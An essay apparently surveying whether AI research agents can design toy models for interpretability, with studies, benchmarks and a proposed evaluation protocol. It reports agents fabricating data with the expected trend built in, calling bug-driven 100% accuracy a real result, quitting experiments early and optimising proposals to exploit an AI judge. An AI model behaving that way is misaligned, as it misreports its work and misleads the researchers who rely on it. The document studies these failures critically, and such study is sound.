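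In an earlier set of attempts, described in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), six agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro handled different stages of a research project, and Claude Code did the programming. The system produced ideas by combining pairs of existing papers, and people chose four of these ideas after consulting the papers' authors. Three failed during the experiments or their evaluation. The fourth became a paper on why a method for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards does not work, and a conference for AI-written research accepted it.

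Trehan and Chopra include "weak scientific taste" among six kinds of failure, meaning that the agents did not recognise basic flaws in their experiments. One hypothesis was so simple that no result could have supported a conclusion, yet the plan for testing it used a search depth of 50,000, which added a lot of computation and no scientific value. The agents ran this experiment with a single random seed. They also recommended it for a six-hour limit on one graphics processor, although it could not finish in that time. Another plan used a fixed dataset for Dreamer, a system that has to learn from new experience as it acts.

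Some examples that Trehan and Chopra attribute to missing expertise involve the same kind of judgement. In one, the agents tested a hypothesis even though their baseline performed 95% below the established level. Comparisons with that baseline were meaningless, because a change that seemed to help might only have repaired part of a broken system.

The agents also simplified to save time, which is the wrong reason when designing a toy model. One project was meant to combine a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions, with a method for planning several steps ahead. When training ran into time limits after 1% of its steps, Claude Code proposed a simpler approach that learned which actions to take without this kind of planning. Its proposal removed a part the project was meant to study because that part was slow, whereas a toy-model designer keeps the part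 she wants to understand and removes others.

All four projects came from one pipeline using models from 2025, and Trehan and Chopra did not run controlled comparisons. People ended most of the failed experiments before the system could try to revise them. The examples show what went wrong, but not how often such failures would occur now.

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, from October 2025, describes similar difficulties from everyday use. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, gave an early version of its agent a model trained on DNA, a sparse autoencoder for that model and the genome of a bacterium, and asked it to "find interesting SAE features". The agent found one that responds to the genes for ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's protein-making machinery. Goodfire's researchers had already published the same feature. So the agent could pick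 out something that experts also considered interesting, although people had supplied the network and the tools for examining it.

The agents were weaker at knowing when an experiment was finished and when to doubt a result. Goodfire attributes this to a lack of tacit expertise, the intuition researchers build up over years. The agents were biased towards optimism, describing a weak score as a "meaningful signal" and accepting 100% accuracy that a bug had caused. When an agent could not download a dataset, it might generate artificial data showing the trend it expected. Toy models normally use artificial data, but these data had the expected result built in, so the experiment could not test it.

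The agents in the shadow evaluations made almost the opposite mistake, giving up good hypotheses after weak tests. Agents may therefore have become more honest about their results without becoming better at judging how strong the evidence is.

### Mechanist and the belief heads

The best evidence that agents can explain something in a network comes from *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026). In its system, separate agents form hypotheses, run experiments, check results and revise the work. The system draws on a library of 32 methods for analysing networks and a database of about 13,000 studies of how AI models work. In the case studies, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7. People set the topic and can intervene at any stage.

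One study examines how language models handle other people's false beliefs. Suppose a prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. A model should answer "New Jersey" when asked where the final is, and "Los Angeles" when asked where James thinks it is. Earlier researchers had shown that models confuse the two. The agent, Mechanist, divided the problem into three kinds of question: about a fact alone, about reality after someone has stated a false belief, and about the belief itself. Wang and colleagues credit Mechanist with this division but elsewhere call it "our distinction", so it is unclear how much of the choice was the agent's.

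The system then looked for the attention heads responsible in Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. It ranked the heads by how strongly small changes in their weights would affect the answers. To test the ranking, it set the output of the top-ranked heads to zero. The table shows the results for the model with about one billion parameters. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model prefers the right answer to one wrong answer, so guessing would score 0.5. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

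| Heads switched off | Accuracy on reality | Accuracy on James's belief | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.86 | 7.96 |
| One head in layer 4 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 8.05 |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 8.23 |

The effects are large and specific. Switching off randomly chosen heads made little difference, and the model's general ability to predict text hardly changed. Without the three later heads, the model scored below 0.5 because it usually gave James's answer, even when the question was about reality, instead of guessing. These heads therefore seem to stop the model from repeating a belief that the prompt has just stated.

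Wang and colleagues call this a "mechanism theory of belief", but a simpler explanation is possible. The belief question nearly repeats an earlier sentence, leaving out its last words, so an induction head could answer by copying those words without representing what James believes. On this account, the layer 4 head copies, and the three later heads suppress the copy when the question is about reality. The ability to answer belief questions appeared early in training, as induction heads do. The comparisons with random heads show that these particular heads matter, but cannot distinguish the two explanations.

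Mechanist also strengthened the relevant heads while a model was answering, which raised accuracy on new questions by 15.3, 8.8 and 3.5 percentage points in three sizes of Pythia, from smallest to largest. This worked better than adding a hint to the prompt. However, the gain was largest in the smallest model, where the system had not found a clear set of heads, so the improvement is weak support for the theory. In the largest of the three, protecting the answer about reality involved about 25 heads instead of three. The system found comparable heads in two other model families, OLMo and Qwen, where the mechanism for reality questions also became more spread out in larger versions.

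### What Mechanist did not build

The system analysed existing networks in all four of its case studies and never designed and trained a small one. For the work on belief, it created a simple set of questions that isolated one behaviour. This did not make the network any simpler, and people had already chosen how to train it.

Its study of "subliminal learning" came closer to a toy model with simple data. In subliminal learning, one model picks up a preference from another through training data that seem unrelated to it. The system trained an image generator to draw bananas when asked for a fruit, had it produce more fruit pictures, and removed every picture of a banana. A second copy of the original generator, trained on 164 of the remaining pictures, drew bananas in 25.6% of tests when asked for its favourite fruit, compared with 2.1% for a copy trained on pictures from an ordinary generator.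 This clear comparison shows that the preference passes from one model to another, but it doesn't explain how. Other researchers had already discovered the basic effect with text.

Mechanist's designers also compared it with Claude Code and the AI Scientist by having each system test claims from 16 recent papers without access to the papers themselves. Human experts gave Mechanist 83.3% for experimental design, and across the four aspects they scored, it was about 9 to 13 points ahead of Claude Code. This is useful evidence that an agent can choose suitable data, controls and methods of analysis. But these systems were given the claims to test, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide which claims were worth testing.

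A toy model could help settle what the belief heads do. A designer could train a small Transformer on invented facts, then contradict some of them with statements about what a person believes and others with text that mentions no one. If the same heads handled both, copying would be the better explanation. If the network developed separate heads for beliefs, the designer could vary how often the training text mentioned beliefs and predict when such heads should appear in Pythia. Mechanist could run most of the analysis with its 32 methods for examining networks, but it has no method for deciding what small network to build.

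## Whether the designer's judgment can be written down, learned or replaced by search

An agent could acquire the judgment that Mechanist lacks from a method people write down or from the results of many experiments, or it could try so many toy models that it hardly needs judgment. Researchers often call this judgment taste. In the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, Olah describes taste as the ability to pick good problems and good ways of attacking them. He distinguishes it from technique, such as training networks and writing code, and thinks taste is probably harder to develop.

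### Writing the method down

Liu wrote his line about 10% talent for readers who suspect that only a genius could have invented the Ising model. He argues that anyone who works hard with the right method can outdo a genius who relies on talent alone. Most of the method is interpolation, his habit of changing one thing at a time between the toy model and the real network. He also passes on advice from his doctoral supervisor, Max Tegmark, to replace something you don't understand with something simpler that you also don't understand, and to repeat this until you start to understand it.

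In *How to ground your ideas?*, Liu adds a routine for testing any argument about why a method works. The researcher builds a toy model in which the argument should hold, then changes the model until the argument fails. Liu insists on looking for failures because people who look only for confirmation tend to find it, and because the failures show when the argument holds. If he can't explain an idea through a toy model, he suspects he doesn't really understand it.

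An agent could follow this routine as it stands. Given the claim that grokking requires weight decay, it would look for a setting where a network groks without weight decay. But the routine doesn't specify which of the network's many properties to change, and some, such as rounding errors in the softmax, are not obvious candidates.

Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) is mostly about how to acquire taste. He calls it a rough note that he might not stand by on reflection. Finding out whether an idea was good often takes months, so a researcher gets feedback only a few times a year. His exercises provide far more feedback, though of lower quality. For example, a student can ask a respected mentor to rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10 and discuss the disagreements, or see what happens when somebody else tries an idea the student once had.

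The exercises include no criteria for rating an idea a 9. Olah also collects suggestions from several people, and the closest to a rule for toy models is Boaz Barak's. He looks for a problem that distils the main obstacle, even if solving it wouldn't sound impressive. Other suggestions contradict the exercises. Christian Szegedy, for example, says that most of his errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns that we hear mainly from stubborn people who succeeded.

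The parts of the designer's job that give quick feedback are the easiest to put into instructions. Nanda's advice to compare prompts that differ in one respect is nearly a procedure, and an agent that applies it badly can find out within minutes. But choosing the wrong phenomenon to study may waste months before anyone notices, so people have had few chances to learn which rules for choosing one work.

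Writing the method down takes almost no effort, and people can inspect and correct the result, but an agent may read an instruction without applying it well. The agents in the shadow evaluations used an exception in their instructions to stop exploring early, and Anthropic's agents did worse when they had to follow prescribed steps. Those instructions concerned the order and length of the work, though, and nobody had given the agents a method for building toy models.

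### Liu's case for learning from experiments

In his essay on AI's need for a "world model", Liu argues that people can eventually put everything into words, including intuition and taste, but that language is not yet enough. Physics needed centuries to develop its language, he argues, and the study of neural networks has barely begun to develop its own.

Liu says the best researchers rely on what he calls "vibe training". Before a run begins, they can often predict fairly accurately what the training curve will look like and how it would change if they doubled the learning rate. They learn to do this partly by seeing many experiments and partly by extracting rules from them. Liu wants AI systems to learn the same mapping from a network's configuration to the course of its training.

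Even good researchers have had little practice by this standard. On a productive day they run three to five rounds of experiments, and they often do the largest runs only once. Most also stay in one subfield. A friend in computer vision told Liu that a certain trick always improved performance. Liu suspected it would hurt performance in language processing, and it did when the friend tried it there.

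Toy models could supply the missing practice because they take little compute and people can control them completely. Liu compares them to the simulated data that roboticists use when real data are scarce. Designing each one by hand is too slow, so he wants to break the design into modules that software can recombine to produce many experiments. He expects that, as in robotics, skills learned in simulation may fail in reality.

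In *Research agents should target knowledge graphs, not papers*, Liu says he thinks present agents lack the understanding that strong researchers have. He compares them to average researchers, whose views shift with each new paper. Strong researchers, he says, have a stable "knowledge graph", a compressed account of why methods work, when they work and what that implies for the next experiment. Liu would like to record such knowledge in a symbolic "language of research", more abstract than English. The raw material might include conversations between mentors and students, or the running commentary in his own blog, but he admits there is little of either.

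### Can language models predict experiments?

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compared a trained model with experts at judging which of two competing ideas from conference papers had won on more benchmarks. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs and given a tool for finding related papers, chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without fine-tuning it scored about 52%, which Wen and colleagues treat as chance. But an answer counted as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places, so a model answering at random each time would have scored about 25%.

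The human comparison used 45 pairs from language processing and 25 researchers, five for each topic. The researchers' majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, and the trained system was right on 64.4%. Picking the best expert for each topic after the fact raised the human score to 60.0%, two pairs fewer than the system got right. The experts spent about nine minutes on each judgment, much less than they would on a project of their own. The trained system also scored 63.6% on a set of 35 unpublished ideas, which it could not have seen in training.

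More recent models predict results well without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose and carry out changes to solutions for eight past machine-learning competitions. They told the models to make the score worse in half of the changes, so that the outcomes would vary. Five models then predicted the new score from the task, the code and the proposed change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the 269 changes, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49). Its R² was 0.94 on one task and 0.39 on another. The study has no human baseline.

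All five models also underestimated large changes. When the score moved by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted 1.2. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a sensible forecaster who is unsure will predict something closer to the average. But it means the models most underestimate the largest effects, which a designer of toy models would most like to find.

The closest test of Liu's argument is *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, by Wang and colleagues (2026). They collected 2,653 records of real experiments on training and running language models, which had used about 172,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much each new change would help, with and without earlier records in its prompt. They scored how well it ranked the changes, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

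| Records in the prompt | Rank correlation without records | With records |
|---|---|---|
| From the same research setting (mean of five settings) | 0.506 | 0.774 |
| Only from other settings (mean of five settings) | 0.628 | 0.729 |

Records helped more than extra reasoning. In one setting, raising the model's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its correlation from 0.609 to 0.648, while adding records at low effort increased it to 0.892. Across 13 language models, the weakest with records outperformed the strongest without them.

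Experience from other settings can still mislead, much as it misled Liu's friend. In one setting that already used an optimiser called Muon, a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon would help. The method looked up the most similar past experiments, and similar changes had mostly helped in other settings. The variant made the network worse, and Opus 5 had predicted almost exactly how much worse without seeing any records of past experiments.

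Wang and colleagues put the records in the prompt without changing the model's weights, so they did not test the pretraining that Liu has in mind. *MLE-World* (2026) comes closer, because it trained a model on the records of past programs. That model correctly predicted the printed output of new machine-learning programs 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best model that relied on prompting.

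These results make it plausible that agents can learn from experiments, but they don't show whether this extends to toy models. Wang and colleagues tested only realistic systems, the smallest with 100 million parameters, so we don't know whether records from toy models would have helped as much. Most of the studies also tested predictions of final scores. A network that groks and one that generalises immediately can both finish near 100%, so a perfect predictor of final scores could miss grokking. Wen and colleagues removed papers that aimed at "understanding" from their data, which probably excluded most work on toy models.

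### Can a model learn which ideas are good?

A designer also needs to judge which results would be worth having. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used citations as the signal for this, training a model on 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period to choose the one with more citations. The model chose correctly for 82.7% of new pairs, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model without this training. It also did well on papers from 2025, after the training period, and at predicting which of two papers got better review scores.

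The model's inputs are titles and abstracts, which researchers normally write after they know the results. It therefore learns to recognise finished work that will be cited, whereas a designer has to choose before there are any results. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations are an imperfect signal and that important papers may take years to collect them.

Ratings from individual researchers avoid that delay, as does Olah's exercise with a mentor. In *TIGER* (2026), two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 ideas, and a model trained on one person's ratings predicted that person's preferences better than models trained on anyone else's. So if Liu rated thousands of problems, an agent might learn to choose them as he would, but it would presumably also learn his blind spots.

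Researchers can also label choices by their outcomes instead of by opinions. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) presents 502 choices between two directions in long tasks, each labelled by which direction later worked out. A model trained on a teacher's explanations of the better choices improved on tasks it had not seen, and its advice raised the success rate of complete attempts. Labelling by outcome works when a task has a recognisable end, but the success of a toy model may depend on whether it explains something in a larger network a year later.

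The best evidence that current models choose experiments well comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which compared 24 experts with models on the same eight open-ended problems in AI development. A separate coding agent ran all the experiments so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. The best expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much computing as Opus 5.5 to reach a comparable score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

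Jaffe and Sherburn count the choice of problem as part of taste but do not measure it. People chose the problems and supplied a score that gave quick feedback. When the score was withheld on four of the tasks, an earlier model, Opus 5, performed about half as well, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The models also seldom repeated an experiment with a new random seed, while the strongest experts first measured the variation between runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that. An agent that doesn't do this will mistake noise in toy models for real phenomena.

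Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 submissions from models, and none contained a component absent from the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so people didn't need to invent components to do well, at least on these tasks.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) let the agents choose the questions. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed a total of 415 small experiments. They ranked their proposals before a separate agent tried to run every one. Three models, including two of the original six, then judged the results. The judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

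The agents were better at proposing experiments than at ranking them. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the agent had written down first. The judges were also language models, so these results are evidence about agreement between models as much as about the worth of the experiments.

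### Searching instead of judging

An agent that can't tell in advance which toy models are worth building could build thousands and look at the results. Liu started doing this by hand in early 2026, pairing random toy datasets with random small networks and watching what happened, without any goal. He says that after enough of these experiments he began to notice structure in the space of possible toy models. The best argument for this approach is that some discoveries are accidental. People noticed loss spikes while reproducing grokking, for example, and an agent that runs more experiments should make more discoveries of that kind.

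Somebody still has to notice the interesting results of a search. Suppose a toy model involves six choices with five options each, which gives 15,625 combinations, and the software records 20 observables for each. That makes 312,500 curves. If 1% of them look odd by chance, a person who spends a minute on each will need about 52 hours to get through those alone, not counting the curves that are odd for a good reason. Search therefore needs a measure of interest, meaning a rule or score for choosing the few results that people look at.

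A fixed rule finds only the kind of pattern its author had in mind. Software that looks for sudden drops in the loss would catch grokking, but it would also catch networks recovering from a learning rate that was too high, and it would miss anything gradual. Liu uses agents to write code and finds that they sometimes make mistakes when they define observables. He relies entirely on his own inspection to interpret the results, which limits the search to what one person can read.

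A better rule is to flag the results that differ most from a learned predictor's predictions. The rule would have to allow for noise, because random failures are also hard to predict. Jaffe and Sherburn measured noise for another purpose, rerunning 24 experiments nine times each to find out how much of a model's prediction error was unavoidable. A result that stays far from the prediction across many seeds is a real anomaly, though it may not be an interesting one.

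The easiest measure to set up is a language model's opinion, and how much search can achieve then depends heavily on the quality of that opinion. Bansal and colleagues use a simple model in which the value of the candidates follows a bell curve. If the judge's scores have a correlation of ρ with the true values, its favourite among n candidates will on average be

ρ × m(n)

standard deviations better than a typical candidate, where m(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws, about 1.54 for ten candidates and 3.24 for a thousand. A judge as accurate as Opus 5.5 was at predicting scores (ρ = 0.7) gets 1.08 from ten candidates. A poor judge with ρ = 0.2 gets only 0.65 from a thousand.

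Language models seem to judge research rather poorly. The first AI Scientist gave 48 of its 50 grokking ideas the same score. Kanke cites studies in which language models strongly favoured approving proposals and matched experts' preferences only partially, or barely better than chance. Human experts can misjudge ideas too. They rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from people, but the models' advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out.

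The bell-curve calculation also assumes that the judge's errors are random, but an agent that optimises for the judge's approval can learn to exploit those errors. Tong and colleagues trained a second model to propose ideas that their citation judge would prefer, and a panel of three language models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. When they replaced the citation judge with the ordinary model it was built from, which had picked the more-cited paper only 58% of the time, the panel still preferred the new ideas 73% of the time. Much of the improvement may therefore be in writing proposals that language models prefer. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas.

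*Reinforcement learning agency and taste* states the general condition that exploration has to improve on the evaluator's judgment faster than the evaluator's errors build up. Searches for proofs and programs meet it because a checker can catch mistakes along the way. Catalyst's evolutionary search had some of the same protection, since an experiment could refute a theory about the clustered neurons, but the opinion that a toy model is interesting can't be tested this way.

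Sampling more ideas from a language model has limits even before anyone judges them. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 agent proposals with papers from human research communities. The agents often arrived at the same problems and motivations as people, but much less often at the same concrete approaches. Sets of proposals up to 17 times larger still levelled off well below the human level. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest marks to ideas that no human paper shared, so these were probably weak ideas rather than neglected opportunities.

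Liu's agent avoids part of this problem by drawing configurations at random instead of asking a language model for ideas, so it doesn't keep returning to the same few. But it can only find configurations that its modules allow.

### Where the three views disagree

If the designer's judgment can be written down, an agent should design better toy models as soon as it has read the method, including for phenomena unlike the examples in the text. If judgment has to be learned from experience, the same text should make little difference, and the agent should improve gradually as it sees more experiments, mostly on networks like the ones in those experiments. Wang and colleagues' results support learning from experience for ranking changes to a given system. If search can replace judgment, the best toy model an agent finds should keep improving as it tries more of them, even if its judge stays the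 same. *IdeaTaste* is evidence against this for ideas that come from language models, but it doesn't test random configurations.

The views also differ on what happens when all of an agent's past experience is misleading. A model trained only on experiments in which networks without weight decay never grokked would probably predict with confidence that the next such network won't grok either. Liu's written routine would have the agent try to break this rule, as it would any other, but doesn't specify where to start. A random search that varied numerical precision could produce an exception but not identify it as one. To recognise the exception, the agent would need to compare it with the trained model's mistaken prediction.

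## How to test whether an agent has designed an illuminating toy model

Whether an agent gets its judgment from written instructions, past experiments or search, people need some way to tell whether the judgment is good. A high score in a supplied setting can't show this, because people have already made most of the design choices. The following test is a proposal assembled from existing methods, and as a whole it is untried:

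1. Pick phenomena whose toy models nobody has published.
2. Hand the design choices to the agent one at a time.
3. Require predictions about a larger network before anyone examines that network.
4. Compare the agent's toy models with human designs and with randomly sampled ones.
5. Have experts judge the designs without knowing who or what produced them.

This is a lot of work, so it makes sense to ask first whether an existing benchmark would do.

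### What existing benchmarks measure

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built *FIND*, a set of over 2,000 small functions whose definitions they knew. One function returns the capital of any country, but returns "undefined" for countries in South America. An agent can run a function on any input but can't see its code, and must describe what the function does. If the function works on numbers or strings of text, the agent must also write code that does the same thing.

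The best agent, which ran on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. That figure is now mainly of historical interest, but the way the agent was scored is still relevant. On string functions, its code scored 0.23 on a test that required exactly the right output. Its written descriptions scored 0.82 on an easier test, in which another language model used the description to pick the right example out of three. A description can leave out a great deal and still pass that test.

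The starting inputs also mattered. For functions that respond to a concept, such as road transport, the agent scored 0.56 when it chose its own words to try and 0.89 when it started with a few examples from a list that people had written. But GPT-4 also scored 0.89 with the examples and no experiments, so the examples accounted for the whole improvement on these functions. In Gordon (2024), *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, Rott Shaham says that agents missed details because they sampled too little where a function behaves irregularly.

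*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a real language model, Gemma-2-9B-IT. A sparse autoencoder had already split the activations in one of the model's layers into 131,072 features. The agent receives a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and must find the feature that best represents it by writing test sentences and seeing which features activate. The score has three parts. Rank compares how prominent the agent's feature and an expert-chosen feature are on relevant text. Activation measures how well the agent's feature separates relevant text from other text, including easily confused cases such as English sentences about Portuguese. Steering measures how much more the model's output expresses the concept when researchers strengthen the feature.

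Ten agents attempted 20 tasks, three times each.

| Score | Experts' feature | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 100.00 | 75.35 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Activation | 98.92 | 92.91 (Kimi K3) |
| Steering | 57.75 | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) |
| Overall | 85.56 | 65.82 (Kimi K3) |

The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features associated with a concept, but much worse at finding ones that influence what the model writes. They also used evidence inconsistently. Claude Opus 5 rejected a candidate for the concept "cat" after finding that it also responded to "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". On another task, it submitted a feature for Portuguese even though the feature had responded more strongly to the agent's own English control sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81).

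The Portuguese task also shows a weakness in the score. An agent can lose many points for finding a feature that works but is less prominent than the experts' feature. GPT-5.6 Sol found a feature that separated Portuguese from other text perfectly and steered the model slightly better than the experts' feature did (88.8 against 85.0). But the feature responded only weakly, so its rank score was 3.97 and its overall score was 64.2, compared with 95.0 for the experts' feature.

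Both benchmarks test whether an agent can work out what an existing system does. A designer also needs to do this after building a toy model, but neither benchmark tests the design itself. People chose the system and the behaviour to explain, and the agent had nothing to simplify. Tan and colleagues list open-ended work, with no concepts chosen in advance, as a future extension.

### Why agreement with a published explanation can mislead

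An easier test would be to give an agent a famous phenomenon, such as grokking, and see whether it arrives at the famous toy model. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) ran an equivalent test on explaining circuits, which are groups of attention heads and other components that perform a task together. They collected six published circuit analyses. For each one, an agent running Claude Opus 4.1 received 20 example prompts and a list of the components, and had to work out what each component does. It formed hypotheses, ran experiments and revised its ideas, using about 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then matched each of its explanations to one of the published ones.

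By this measure the agent looked competitive with human researchers. But a simpler system did about as well by having Claude explain a fixed set of experimental results in one pass, with no chance to test anything. Either the agent's own experiments added little, or the score couldn't detect what they added.

The published explanations were also less reliable than an answer key should be. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples of ordinary text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. In another circuit, the published analysis described 40 heads as fetching the correct object from earlier in the prompt, but one of them attended most to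 that object in just 2% of 500 examples. An agent that described such a head accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the paper.

Another problem was that Claude may have remembered published results instead of working them out. One of the six tasks was the "John and Mary" sentence that Redwood Research had used as its example of a behaviour worth explaining. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the circuit behind this task without giving it any experimental results, it listed specific heads by number and said what each one did. During the analysis, it had not mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms. Its answers were not perfect either, so an imperfect score doesn't rule out recall.

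The researchers then mixed random noise into the experimental results to see whether Claude was using them. Accuracy fell substantially once noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory can't explain all of Claude's accuracy. With less noise, accuracy hardly changed, which could mean that Claude was relying on memory or that it could still make out the pattern.

All this would probably be worse for toy models, because the famous ones are few, and tutorials and later papers describe them in detail. An agent could propose a one-layer Transformer for addition modulo 113 just from knowing the literature on grokking, so the proposal wouldn't show that it can design a toy model itself.

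### Finding phenomena without a published toy model

The phenomena in the test should therefore come from work that isn't public, as the questions do in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues. Researchers with an unpublished toy model could contribute both the phenomenon and a human design to compare with the agent's. Liu's discarded observations would be another source, but someone would first have to design toy models for them.

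Organisers could also invent phenomena by planting a known cause in a network or its training data, then check whether an agent's toy model contains that cause. *auto-psych* (2026) is a precedent from psychology. Its agents recovered models of how people judge randomness, including "psychologically alien" ones that they couldn't have drawn from the literature. But a planted cause may not interest anyone, so invented phenomena should only supplement real ones.

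An unpublished phenomenon can still have an obvious explanation. Claude guessed a mechanism broadly like the published one for one of the six circuits in the pitfalls study, even though it didn't recognise the circuit. Before giving the model any tools, organisers should ask it what toy model it would build and what it expects to find. If its answer matches the human design, the phenomenon is too easy to guess and should be left out. Organisers can use each phenomenon only until they publish it, because later models may train on the results.

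### Handing over the choices one at a time

If an agent makes every choice itself and the toy model turns out badly, it is hard to tell which choice caused the problem. The agent should therefore start by choosing only what to vary, since that is the choice with the most evidence of success, and then take over the others.

| Stage | People supply | The agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Varying | A phenomenon, a small network and its data | What to vary and measure |
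| Removing | A phenomenon in a realistic network | What to remove, vary and measure |
| Isolating | A realistic network and a broad topic | The phenomenon and everything after it |

Imbue's agents worked at the varying stage when they explained the clustered neurons. An agent that does well there but fails at the removing stage probably can't simplify a network without losing what matters. Organisers should use a different phenomenon at each stage, or a fresh copy of the agent with no record of the earlier stage. Otherwise, the small network that people supplied for the varying stage would show the agent what to remove.

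A designer who removes the wrong thing when simplifying a network leaves nothing useful to vary in the experiments, so one mistake can look like two. To find out where the agent went wrong, organisers can give its simplified network to a human expert. If the expert can't learn anything from it either, the simplification was bad. If the expert succeeds, the agent's experiments were at fault.

At the varying stage, some of the supplied toy models should contain a flaw like the random matrix in the model of compressed computation, which produced the apparent effect through noise. An agent that merely explores the setting will report the effect, but a good designer will remove the matrix and report that the effect disappears.

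### Predictions before anyone looks

The agent should write down its predictions about a larger network, and the organisers should store them, before anyone runs that network. Each prediction should name the quantity to measure, the direction and size of the change, and the result that would count against the toy model. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) uses the same safeguard in another field. In that study, coding agents build a simulation of people playing a game over a network, and a fixed program compares the simulation with real sessions that the agents haven't seen.

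Whether a prediction passes can depend on how precise it is. In the toy model of sparse attention, doubling the input length doubles the initial plateau, but the scaling measured in the Transformer implies a factor of only about 1.74. The prediction that longer inputs lengthen the plateau therefore passes, while the prediction that doubling the input length doubles the plateau fails. An agent that chooses between these versions after seeing the result can claim success regardless of which one it originally had in mind.

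The toy model should also get credit only for what it adds. Language models can often predict the direction of an experiment's result without a toy model. So a second copy of the language model should predict the same results without seeing the toy model, and a third should predict them after reading the agent's explanation. If both get eight out of ten right, the toy model didn't improve the predictions.

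Imbue already scores theories partly in this way. Catalyst's evolutionary search rates every theory on five dimensions:

- **Prediction:** A language model picks up to ten past experiments that bear on the phenomenon. Separate agents each read one theory and predict the results, which they can't see, or decline if the theory doesn't cover the case. Another agent ranks the predictions by accuracy, and a theory also earns credit for covering more of the experiments.
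- **Soundness:** An agent judges how serious the mathematical and logical flaws are that reviewers have found.
- **Completeness:** An agent ranks the theories by how fully they explain the phenomenon.
- **Length:** A theory scores higher if its main part is shorter.
- **Adherence:** An agent checks whether the theory follows the user's instructions.

These scores are useful for choosing between explanations of a phenomenon, but they miss much of what makes a toy model illuminating. The experiments come from Catalyst's own search, so a theory of a small network can get full marks for prediction without anyone testing a larger network. A theory may also have been developed using some of the same experiments, which makes their results easy to "predict". Prediction and completeness are both scored by ranking theories against each other, so the best theory in a weak group still ranks first.

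None of the five dimensions covers the choice of phenomenon or the simplicity of the network, because the user supplies both. Imbue acknowledges that the scoring is incomplete. In discussing mathematics, it also mentions a standard that the dimensions don't capture: an important theorem makes many further discoveries possible. The equivalent for toy models would be whether other researchers go on to use them, which can take years to find out.

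### Human designs and random ones

A score means little without something to compare it with. Haklay and colleagues' second way of evaluating agents, which doesn't need a published explanation, scores how well an agent has sorted attention heads into groups. It is based on the idea that swapping the weights of two heads that do the same job should barely change the model's output. Higher scores are better, and the researchers scored the experts' groups and random groups in the same way for comparison.

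On the "John and Mary" task in GPT-2 small, random groups averaged −0.28, the agent's averaged 0.03 and the experts' scored 0.21. On a task about the colours of objects, the agent's average of 0.01 was almost the same as the experts' 0.02. On a task about fetching objects, the agent's −0.13 was much closer to the random groups' −0.24 than to the experts' 0.17. Without the random and expert scores for comparison, −0.13 and 0.01 would both look like poor scores. But in one of the five tasks where the researchers used this measure, it had almost no relation to agreement with the experts' groups.

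Toy models need the same two comparisons, with a human design and a random one. The human design should come from someone who had the same description of the phenomenon as the agent and, as far as possible, the same computing budget. People will usually take longer than the agent, so the organisers should report both times. For the random design, software can combine small networks and simple datasets at random, as Liu's agent does, and keep the combinations that show the phenomenon. The organisers then pick one at random and have the same language model write an explanation of it.

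The random designs also provide a check on the test itself. If judges can't tell the human designs from the random ones, we can't expect them to recognise a good design from an agent. And if the agent's designs beat random ones only when the agent has run far more experiments, its advantage may come from the extra experiments rather than its judgment.

### Blind judging

The judging in the shadow evaluations was not blind. For toy models, the researchers who did the unpublished work could supply the human design instead of grading, and other specialists in the same area could judge. The organisers should put every design into the same format and length, because graders in the shadow evaluations complained about dense, hedged prose that would have identified the agent's papers at once. Afterwards, the judges should guess which designs came from an agent. If they guess much better than chance,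 the judging wasn't blind.

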